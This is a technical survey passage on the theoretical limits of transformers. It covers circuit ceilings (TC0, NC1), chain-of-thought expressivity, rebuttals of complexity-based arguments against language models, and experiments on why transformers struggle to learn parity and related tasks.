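They leave the succinctness of softmax transformers to future work and cite *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* as an initial attempt. That paper proves that if a softmax transformer with fixed precision, including inside attention, accepts any word, it accepts one of length at most exponential in the transformer's size. The bound is tight, because a transformer with p-bit numbers can be built to accept only words with at least 2ᵖ a's. Model satisfiability is therefore in NEXPTIME here too. Arguing from the shortest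 accepted word can then show at most an exponential succinctness advantage over finite automata, and none over temporal logic or recurrent networks. Without rounding inside attention, model satisfiability is undecidable.

Limiting some softmax attention heads to nearby positions could restore part of the construction. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that heads limited to the last k positions add operators for "at one of the last k positions". Such heads could read the counter bits, but the tile below is 2ᴺ blocks back, far outside a short window. The language of keys and values only requires checking whether any earlier block has the same key and the opposite value, so a mixture of local and global heads may be able to describe it compactly.

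The other change is to add a term to the scores that favours later positions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) proves that softmax can then imitate rightmost attention. If the best score exceeds the next lower one by γ, the error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, or about 0.0002 times for γ = 10. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the success of positional encodings such as ALiBi, which favour recent tokens. If the penalty is proportional to distance, one wrong counter bit in the tiling construction would have to lower the score by more than the penalty for the distance of a whole row, so the scores would need a little more than N bits. This is still polynomial, so the hardness result may well hold again for softmax transformers with such encodings, but it would need its own proof.

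### Transformers without large counters

Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that their hardness proof requires transformers that encode large counters. They propose looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters and may be easier to verify. Their NEXPTIME bound for leftmost attention is a step toward this. They also leave open whether training can find succinct transformers and call the experimental evidence mixed.

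They also propose trying automated software verification methods on transformers despite the worst-case complexity. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, the small counting language related to softmax transformers. It translates each C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, where every count becomes an integer variable that the program updates at each token. Existing Lustre verification tools can then check whether two programs are equivalent or whether a program accepts at least one word.

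These questions are undecidable for C-RASP in general, so the tools must fail on some programs. But on benchmarks from earlier papers, finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The method doesn't yet apply to trained weights, because the known translations from transformers into C-RASP cover only an idealised class. Jiang and colleagues therefore learn their programs from examples of accepted and rejected words, using a random local search instead of gradient descent.

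## Circuit ceilings and the claims drawn from them

The hardness proofs in the previous sections build logic gates out of network units. Conversely, a circuit of logic gates can reproduce everything a transformer does in one forward pass (one run through its layers). If such a circuit is always small and shallow, no choice of weights lets the transformer solve a problem that small, shallow circuits can't solve. Most capacity ceilings for transformers come from this method. Some sceptics of language models have used complexity theory to reach much broader conclusions, and this section examines two of their arguments.

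### Simulating a transformer with threshold gates

As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the method, one makes a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then connects these circuits layer by layer. Consider a transformer with a fixed number of layers, vectors of fixed length and log-precision arithmetic. For an input of n tokens, each vector then has at most c·log₂ n bits for some constant c. With ordinary fixed-point numbers, two circuit gadgets are enough:

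- A lookup table computes any function of m bits, with one "and" gate for each of the 2ᵐ possible inputs. That was far too many for a reduction from SAT, but here m is at most a constant times log₂ n, so 2ᵐ is only a power of n. Lookup tables can handle attention scores, exponentials, divisions and whole feedforward networks.
- An adder sums n numbers, which attention needs for its weighted averages. Each number is smaller than some fixed power of n, so a lookup table can turn it into a row of wires with that many 1s (five 1s for the number 5). For every k, one threshold gate tests whether at least k of all these wires carry a 1, and another lookup table converts the result to binary.

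Both gadgets have constant depth. If one layer takes 20 levels of gates, 30 layers take 600, however long the input is. The circuit gets wider as the input grows, but its size stays polynomial in the input's length, so the transformer can solve only problems in TC0.

The argument needs a fixed number of layers, since otherwise the circuit would get deeper as the input grows. It also needs low precision, because with n bits per number the lookup tables would have exponentially many rows and the argument would give no ceiling.

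With a constant number of bits of precision, the ceiling drops to AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve without threshold gates. Such a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long input, because a weight of 1/n eventually rounds to 0. It also can't solve the majority problem, which asks whether more than half of the input bits are 1, at every length, because majority has been proved unconditionally to lie outside AC0. A log-precision transformer can solve majority by using one attention head to average the bits and a feedforward network to compare the average with 1/2.

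### Rearranging five objects

Impossibility results for log-precision transformers usually depend on an unproved assumption. The standard example is the problem of deciding whether a list of n rearrangements of five objects, carried out in order, returns every object to its original place. A person could solve this by moving five cards around, and a finite automaton needs only 120 states, one for each order of the objects.

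This problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that can be solved by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n. It belongs to NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million rearrangements.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also hard for NC1. His proof uses a gadget for "and" that consists entirely of rearrangements. Let P move the object in place 1 to place 2, and so on along the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let Q follow the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. A true first input means "do P", a true second input means "do Q", and a false input means "do nothing". The gadget applies the first input, applies the second, undoes the first and undoes the second. If either input is false, the remaining steps cancel out.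 If both are true, the objects move as follows:

| Starting place | After P | After Q | After undoing P | After undoing Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result is the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1, which again runs through all five places, so after a fixed relabelling of the places it can serve as "true" for the next gate. A "not" gate undoes the cycle afterwards, so "true" becomes no movement and "false" becomes the reversed cycle. The method fails with four or fewer objects because nested gadgets eventually move nothing.

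Each "and" uses both of its inputs twice, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most about 4ᵈ rearrangements. At depth c·log₂ n, the list has at most about n²ᶜ entries, which is polynomial in n. Any NC1 circuit can therefore be evaluated by combining rearrangements, and a TC0 circuit can do the translation.

If one log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers solved the problem at every length, the problem would be in TC0, and so would everything in NC1. Since TC0 lies inside NC1, the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists think they differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that TC0 differs from P, and Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

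The ceiling applies to solving the problem at every length. It doesn't stop a deep transformer from solving the problem on every input it can read, although training may not find suitable weights. With the method described earlier for simulating a finite automaton, each layer doubles the number of rearrangements that a position has combined, so after L layers the last position has combined 2ᴸ. A feedforward network only has to look up the combination of two rearrangements, for which there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases. Eighteen layers are enough to combine 262,144 rearrangements, more than would fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens.

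### How close the floors come to the ceilings

A ceiling is most informative when a construction by hand nearly reaches it. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results of both kinds for transformers that answer after a single forward pass:

| Transformer | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, any rational precision | AC0 | first-order logic with arbitrary tests on single positions, but not all of AC0 |
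| Softmax, constant number of bits | AC0 | all of AC0, if vectors may grow with the input |
| Softmax, log-precision | TC0 | all of TC0, if vectors may grow with the input |

The tests in the first row can be of any kind, such as whether a position's number is prime. Unique hard attention has the lower ceiling because it copies one vector instead of summing n of them, so the circuit needs no threshold gates.

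The last two lower bounds match their upper bounds only if the length of the vectors can grow polynomially with n. Each input length then gets its own network, just as it gets its own circuit in the definition of TC0. A trained model's vectors have a fixed length, so these lower bounds don't establish that it can compute everything in TC0.

Constructions that depend on the input length can also solve problems that no algorithm can. Suppose the designer may put any bit in the positional embedding for inputs of length n, and chooses 1 if the n-th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A transformer that copies this bit to its output solves the halting problem. Yang and colleagues recommend ruling this out by requiring that a fast algorithm can compute the weights and embeddings for each maximum length. Some of the parts in their collection, such as comparisons and the product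 of two numbers, are only approximate, so a floor built from them may need finer precision on longer inputs.

### What intermediate tokens add

The ceilings apply to a single forward pass. A model that generates a chain of thought runs its layers again for every token, with the earlier tokens as input, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

For the five objects, the model can write the current order after each rearrangement. Each new token depends only on the previous token and the next rearrangement in the list. A small transformer can therefore solve the problem for lists of any length n with n intermediate tokens.

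How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Kolaitis and Sengupta list these results for log-precision transformers:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Attention | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | softmax | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to n | average-hard | all linear-time problems, none that need more than quadratic time |
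| polynomial in n | average-hard | exactly P |
| unlimited | softmax | everything a Turing machine can solve |

The first row holds even though each token adds a sequential step, because a model that writes only c·log₂ n tokens from a fixed vocabulary has only polynomially many possible texts in n. A circuit can examine all of them in parallel, check for each token whether the model would have written it, and keep the one text that passes. With n tokens, there are exponentially many texts, so this method is no longer available.

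The usual way for a transformer to simulate a Turing machine is to write one token per step, recording the symbol written and the movement of the machine's read-write head. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all past movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then. This exact lookup is easy with hard attention but difficult with softmax. The 2025 proof by Jiang and colleagues that softmax transformers are Turing-complete avoids the lookup by simulating counter machines, which only requires counting tokens.

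A small example is a program that accepts a word of a's if their number is even. It writes the tokens "odd" and "even" by these rules:

- Write "odd" if the last token is a or "even" and there are more a's than written tokens.
- Write "even" if the last token is "odd" and there are more a's than written tokens.
- Accept if the last token is "even" and the two numbers are equal.

For four a's, the program writes "odd, even, odd, even" and accepts. For three, it writes "odd, even, odd" and stops without accepting, because no rule applies. The last token gives the machine's state, and the difference between the numbers of "odd" and "even" tokens gives its counter. A larger machine has one kind of token for each transition, and each counter is a fixed linear combination of token counts. The rules form a C-RASP program, so they translate into a softmax transformer.

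The theorem makes the idealised assumptions that attention scores grow with log n and that hidden units can jump from 0 to 1, which ReLU units can only approximate. Counting loses the order of the input, so these programs can't recognise palindromes without positional information. Jiang and colleagues obtain the result for all words by adding relative positional encodings, which adjust the attention between two tokens according to their positions.

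They also prove that an idealised learning procedure finds a transformer that is correct on inputs of every length, provided the training inputs go up to a sufficient length. The procedure sees the correct chain of thought for every input up to that length and chooses a simple transformer that reproduces all of them. The theorem doesn't give the length needed, and gradient descent may not behave like the idealised procedure.

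Turing-completeness does not guarantee speed, and this construction is slow. A counter that changes by a fixed amount per token needs about 2⁴⁰ tokens (roughly a trillion) to reach a number that encodes 40 bits of memory. The average-hard constructions for P are far more efficient.

### From the cost of a forward pass to the limits of agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that the number of operations a language model performs limits the tasks it can carry out. By their estimate, a forward pass on N tokens with vectors of length d takes on the order of N²·d operations, however hard the question is. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on every 17-token prompt they describe, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

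A model can't correctly complete a task that requires more steps than it performs, except by luck. Sikka and Sikka support this with Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem, by which more running time makes it possible to solve more problems. Their own theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They count accidentally correct answers as hallucinations too. They add that one agent can't check another's work on such tasks, because checking is often at least as hard as the task itself.

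A limit on one forward pass does not carry over to a whole answer, because the time hierarchy theorem limits total running time and a model runs its layers once for every token it writes. At the measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, almost 6,000 times as many as the prompt alone. A model can also write more tokens for a larger problem. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, some transformers solve every problem in P, including all those that need cubic time, so the claimed theorem is false for models that may write that much.

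Sikka and Sikka anticipate the question whether reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer, escape the limit. They say they intend to analyse it more rigorously, but give two reasons for doubting it:

- The basic operation has the same complexity as before. This is true but doesn't limit the total, just as the fixed cost of a single processor instruction doesn't limit what a program can compute.
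- The token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a real limit. Moving a tower of 20 disks in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which they mention, takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens can't list them all.

Every computer with a time limit has a limit of the second kind, but an agent can often work around it. The agent can write and run a program of a few lines that prints all the moves, leaving the long computation to an ordinary computer. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents.

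Several of their examples need less computation than they assume. One is the task of listing all strings of length k over n tokens, which they extend to the question of how many such strings there are. The list is exponentially long, but the number of strings is nᵏ, which takes only a few multiplications to compute. Another example is matrix multiplication, for which they give the n³ steps of the textbook method. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that lists them has a length N of at least 20,000 tokens. N² is then at least 400 million, while the textbook method takes one million multiplications, so the task is well within the limit by their own measure.

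Matrix multiplication is also a counterexample to the claim about checking. To test whether AB = C, one can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and if C is wrong, the test detects the error with probability at least one half. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of missing an error below one in a million.

Their main example for checking is the travelling salesperson problem, specifically confirming that a given route through n cities is the shortest. For 20 cities, they count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, but this count forbids bounds and other shortcuts. A standard method that stores the best partial route for each set of cities needs only about 20² × 2²⁰, or 400 million, steps. The problem is still hard in the worst case as n grows, but an agent may face instances that are small or have helpful structure, like the SAT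 formulas in the verification competition.

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of both claims, because finding a proof can be extremely hard while checking each step is routine. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. Lean's checker is an ordinary program, so the amount of computation in a forward pass doesn't affect whether verification succeeds.

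In 2026, AI systems also settled a research question, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports eight independent trials without web search, each with brainstorming, execution and review stages. All eight produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, using 106,700 reasoning tokens on average. Deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof of a given length is NP-complete if the length is written in unary, but this worst-case result was no guide to how hard the conjecture would be for the model.

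### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that a suitable program exists, but claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look human-like only in tests that aren't rigorous enough.

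In the AI-by-Learning problem, a learner can draw as many examples as it has time for from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation and a human behaviour in it. It must find a program of at most K symbols that chooses an appropriate behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, chance is 1%. If situations are described in n = 100 bits and the margin over chance is set at 1/n², the program must choose appropriately 1.01% of the time. The data contain no errors, the learner may use any method, and it needs to succeed only with a small but not negligible probability.

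The reduction starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem about an unknown distribution of pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. The solver knows that one of two cases holds: either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. It has to find out which. Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that this is intractable, under the standard assumption that fast randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems. A fast learner for AI-by-Learning would solve it as follows:

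- Give the learner samples from the unknown distribution, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K = k.
- Test the program it returns on fresh samples.
- Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
- Answer "perfect" if this program is noticeably better than guessing, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the learner is guaranteed to beat chance in some of the runs. If no program of size k beats chance, the learner can't return one. So the procedure gives the right answer with high probability. This contradicts the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance, so no fast learner of this kind exists.

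Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. The samples in that step come from the distribution given by the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which may be unrelated to human behaviour. A learner that works on human behaviour may fail on these samples, so the reduction is valid only for a learner that works on every distribution from which an algorithm can sample efficiently. It has been well known since the 1980s that no such learner exists, but this doesn't imply that human behaviour is hard to learn.

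Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with the correct labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that it is intractable to learn the trivial task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

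Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they simplified the learner's task in many ways. But they also made it harder by allowing any distribution, and they don't show that the simplifications outweigh this. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether the formula belongs to an easy type.

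D is not completely arbitrary, because an algorithm must be able to sample from it efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij present this restriction as significant, but it excludes too little to be a good defence. It still permits meaningless strings and the outputs of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. Another possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to predict as any computation. Guerzhoy replies that people may mostly follow known algorithms, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out essential information, such as the secret key to an encrypted message, prediction fails for reasons that have little to do with learning human cognition.

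The low target also counts against the conclusion that van Rooij and colleagues draw about present systems. A random string of letters is almost never an appropriate reply to a question, so any chatbot that usually answers in relevant sentences beats chance by a wide margin. They accept that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations and say that the computation required explodes as situations become more complex. But NP-hardness alone doesn't determine the size at which that happens, so it can't support a forecast for the next few decades.

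A version of Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. It argues only that the proof leaves open whether human-like behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) goes further, arguing from evolution that if no physical process can efficiently produce beings with human-level language, then either P equals NP or their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument has a weakness similar to the one Guerzhoy found in the proof. Intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, but evolution produced human language once, at one size, over billions of years, and didn't have to learn it from samples of human behaviour.

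## Parity and eighteen other tasks: what trained transformers learn

A capacity floor shows that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them in small steps from a random starting point, and it can fail even where a simple construction by hand succeeds. The best-known example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and stay correct on strings longer than those in training. Transformers consistently have trouble with it, although several researchers have built transformers by hand that compute parity at every length.

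### Parity by hand

Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers computes parity at every length. Hahn also proved a limit for transformers with softmax attention but no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical models include. In these transformers, each position in a string of n bits gets roughly 1/n of the attention, so flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n. Because flipping a bit always changes the parity, the outputs for odd and even numbers of 1s become almost equal on long strings.

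Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless built a two-layer softmax transformer that gives the right answer at every length. Its embedding at position i contains the fraction i/n and the number cos(iπ), which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. If the string has k ones, the transformer finds the parity of k as follows:

- The first attention layer averages the bits, so every position receives k/n.
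- Each position compares k/n with its own i/n, and only position k finds a match.
- The second attention layer tests whether position k is even or odd.

The string 10110 contains three 1s, so k is 3, and because position 3 is odd, the parity is odd. The right answer's lead over the wrong one shrinks as the string gets longer, as Hahn's limit requires, but layer normalisation can enlarge it again. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note that Chiang and Cholak could not find such a solution by training.

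The embedding in this construction depends on the length of the string, which a model that reads from left to right doesn't know in advance. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer transformer, but every position must be able to see the whole string, and the paper gives no bound on how fast the numbers in the embedding grow. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes both limitations with a four-layer transformer that uses softmax attention and no layer normalisation. The numbers in its embedding grow only polynomially. The more probable token counts as the answer, however small the difference in probability.

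### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output. Its average sensitivity at length n is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings.

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every string of three bits has sensitivity 3, and the average is also 3. For majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are 1, the eight strings differ:

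| Strings | Flips that change the majority | Flips that change the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 0 | 3 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 2 (either of the 0s) | 3 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 2 (either of the 1s) | 3 |
| Average | 12/8 = 1.5 | 3 |

The gap in average sensitivity between parity and majority widens as strings get longer. At 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. Majority's is lower because flipping one bit changes the majority only when the string is almost evenly balanced. For n-bit strings, the average is n for parity and proportional to √n for majority.

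Kozachinskiy and colleagues use this difference to prove that one layer is never enough to compute parity, which had been an open question. In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Apart from that position's own bit, which the proof treats separately, each term in the attention sums depends on a single bit. Each number a head produces is therefore one weighted sum of the bits divided by another, and the answer depends on a fixed number of such sums, however long the string is. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem implies that the network outputs 1 exactly when a fixed combination of polynomial inequalities in these sums holds. A theorem by Kane bounds the average sensitivity of each inequality by √n times a power of log n, which for long strings is less than parity's average sensitivity of n. Majority, which one layer can compute, comes close to this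 bound.

With more layers, a transformer can compute parity, but the solution is fragile. A flipped bit changes an average by only about 1/n, so a later step must magnify the change. Hahn and Rofin attribute this magnification to layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the standard deviation is about 0.0008, so dividing by it multiplies differences between entries by about 1,225. The factor is this large only because the entries are almost equal. If a slightly different weight raises the first entry by 0.1, the factor drops to about 21.

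Their main theorem makes this precise for any transformer whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers. If the two answers are written as 1 and −1, changing the weights by a small amount in a random direction produces a mean squared change in the output of at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. This holds however small the change in the weights is, provided the strings are long enough. For parity the ratio is 1, so the altered network is about as far from the original answers as a network that always outputs 0. For majority the ratio tends to 0, so the theorem does not rule out a small change in the output.

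Weights that compute parity therefore sit in a very narrow pit in the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), and the pit gets narrower as the strings get longer. The theorem doesn't prove that training can't find the pit, but Hahn and Rofin argue that its narrowness explains why parity is hard to learn. Their measurements support this. When they trained transformers on longer strings, the loss around the solution became steeper for parity but hardly changed for majority. The effect also disappears if the model can write intermediate results, such as the parity of the bits read so far.

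### Random starting weights

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study how often random weights give a sensitive function in the first place. They count the strings of sensitivity 0, at which no single flip changes the answer. For layer normalisation without the small constant that usually prevents division by zero, they prove that a random transformer with L layers of width D almost surely has at least

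N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large length N. Parity has none. The weights that compute it at every length, with a fixed minimum lead for the right answer, therefore have probability zero.

Random transformers are biased toward low sensitivity more strongly than chance would explain. If a function's answer for each string is chosen by tossing a coin, the expected number of strings with sensitivity 0 is one, and about 37% of such functions have none.

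However, the theorem is a poor guide to what training can achieve at ordinary lengths. It also covers the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Yet all the models that Kövér and colleagues trained on this function learned it perfectly at length 100. They explain that the theorem only takes effect at sufficiently large lengths. For 4 layers of width 256, the formula gives about N^26.9, where N is the length. This is more than the total number of strings when N is below 207, so the guarantee can't hold at those lengths.

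The abstract describes functions without strings of sensitivity 0 as "provably unlearnable", but the proof concerns randomly drawn weights, and training moves away from those. To connect random weights to trained ones, Kövér and colleagues use an analogy between training and Bayesian inference, which they acknowledge is inexact. They also prove that when layer normalisation includes its usual constant, every fixed transformer eventually fails on every function that isn't constant. This includes majority, which transformers learn well, so the result can't separate easy tasks from hard ones.

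The experiments support the existence of a bias toward low sensitivity. They tested 500 random transformers with two to six layers for each of four ways of drawing the weights. The great majority of the 100-bit test strings had a sensitivity at or near 0. Trained models reached the correct sensitivity pattern for majority and the first bit. On parity, training raised the sensitivity of some strings but never produced the correct pattern.

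### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Parity is only one task, and several theories explain why it should be hard. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories on 19 tasks. They worked out whether each theory predicts that each task is easy or hard for a transformer that answers in one forward pass, and proved new results where the literature had none.

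| Theory | A task counts as easy if | Tasks predicted easy |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | masked transformers with hard attention can recognise it | 8 of 19 |
| AC0 | small circuits of constant depth can solve it | 13 of 19 |
| TC0 | such circuits can solve it with threshold gates | 17 of 19 |
| C-RASP | a fixed program that counts earlier positions can solve it | 7 of 19 |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines with limited memory can solve it in a constant number of message rounds | 17 of 19 |
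| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) | wherever one splits the input, a constant amount of information from the first part is enough | 13 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | its average sensitivity grows more slowly than n | 8 of 9 |

Of the seven theories, only the sensitivity theory is about learning, and it covers only tasks on bit strings. The others concern what transformers, or simplified models of them, can express. AC0 and TC0 are upper bounds, so "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. Because C-RASP is a lower bound, a "hard" task is only one that the language has no program for.

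They then ran three kinds of experiment:

- **Same length.** They trained a transformer with 4 layers, width 256 and 4 heads on inputs of one size and tested it on new inputs of that size. The sizes were 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, with between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five random seeds for each combination.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, with 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding and five seeds for each.
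- **Pretrained models.** They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off and sizes up to 128.

A model solved a task at a given size if it scored at least 90% on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of the best constant answer and 100% is perfect accuracy. For a question with two equally likely answers, this means being right 95% of the time. For tasks with long answers, such as addition, the model had to get the whole answer right in 90% of cases. Altabaa and colleagues graded a task as easy if at least one model solved it at the largest size. In the test on longer inputs, that model also had to solve it at every smaller size.

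The table gives the outcomes, with the predictions of C-RASP for comparison. A dash means that the experiment didn't apply.

| Task | Question | C-RASP | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All/Any | Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Majority | Are at least half of the bits 1? | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Parity | Is the number of 1s odd? | hard | hard | hard | hard |
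| Index | Which symbol is at the position named at the end? | hard | easy | – | hard |
| Index-All/Any | Are all, or any, of the bits at two or three named positions 1? | hard | hard | – | hard |
| Index-Parity | Is the number of 1s at the named positions odd? | hard | hard | – | hard |
| Sparse-All/Any | As Index-All/Any, but with fixed positions that the model must discover | easy | easy | easy | – |
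| Sparse-Parity | As Index-Parity, but with fixed positions that the model must discover | easy | easy | easy | – |
| Binary addition | What is the sum of two n-bit numbers? | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Dyck-1, bounded | Which brackets may come next, with one type of bracket and limited nesting? | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Dyck-1, unbounded | The same without a limit on nesting | easy | hard | easy | hard |
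| Dyck-2, bounded | Two types of bracket, limited nesting | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Dyck-2, unbounded | Two types of bracket, no limit | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| 1-hop induction | Which symbol followed the last symbol when it previously occurred? | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| 2-hop induction | The same lookup, repeated from the position it leads to | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| 3-hop induction | The same lookup, three times | hard | hard | hard | hard |
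| Edge existence | Does a list of arrows between points contain a given arrow? | hard | hard | hard | easy |
| Directed reachability | Do the arrows lead from one given point to another? | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Undirected reachability | The same, ignoring the arrows' directions | hard | hard | hard | hard |

### How many predictions were right

Altabaa and colleagues count how often each theory's predictions match the outcomes. For comparison, the last row below gives the score for predicting that every task is hard. The paper doesn't report this baseline, but it follows from the outcomes in the table above.

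| Prediction | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

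C-RASP is the best predictor of what small transformers learn. Among the theories that cover all the tasks, only C-RASP beats the simple rule on longer inputs. TC0 and MPC do worse than the rule in all three experiments. For pretrained models, no theory predicts nearly as well as the rule, because those models solved only two of the 17 tasks.

In the experiment on inputs of the same length, the seven theories' "hard" predictions were right more often (34 of 40, or 85%) than their "easy" ones (47 of 83, or 57%). Part of this difference arises because 58% of the tasks turned out to be hard. The rest fits the fact that "easy" predictions often rest on hand-chosen weights, or only on the absence of a known obstacle, neither of which guarantees that training will succeed.

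Small differences between these scores mean little, because several of the 19 tasks are closely related and some grades depend on very few models. In the test on longer inputs, one trained model out of 135 solved unbounded Dyck-1. Without that model, C-RASP would score 12 instead of 13 and the simple rule 11 instead of 10. Sparse-Parity counts as easy on inputs of the same length, but from size 64 up, at most one of the 25 training runs at each size succeeded.

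Architecture also affects the grades. The small transformer in the first experiment used rotary positional encoding, which represents positions by rotating vectors, and solved unbounded Dyck-1 only up to size 64. The one model that reached size 256 in the second experiment had no positional encoding, only a marker at the start of the input. Other tasks needed other encodings. Encodings of the distance between two positions worked for 1-hop induction, and fixed sine waves worked for a version of Index that refers only to the first 20 positions. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding suits which task.

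### Right predictions with the wrong cause

Parity should be hard by the star-free, AC0 and C-RASP criteria, because none of these classes can express it at every length. But the small transformer already failed at length 8, where these limits don't apply. There are only 256 strings of that length, and a network with about three million weights has ample room to memorise their answers. The largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times, but accuracy on a sample of the training data was still only 49.7% to 59.1% across the five seeds, not much better than guessing.

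The obstacle at this length must therefore lie in training. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause. The experiment can't confirm this, because the theory rests on a theorem about long strings. Each run also lasted only 2,048 training steps, so longer training might overcome the failure.

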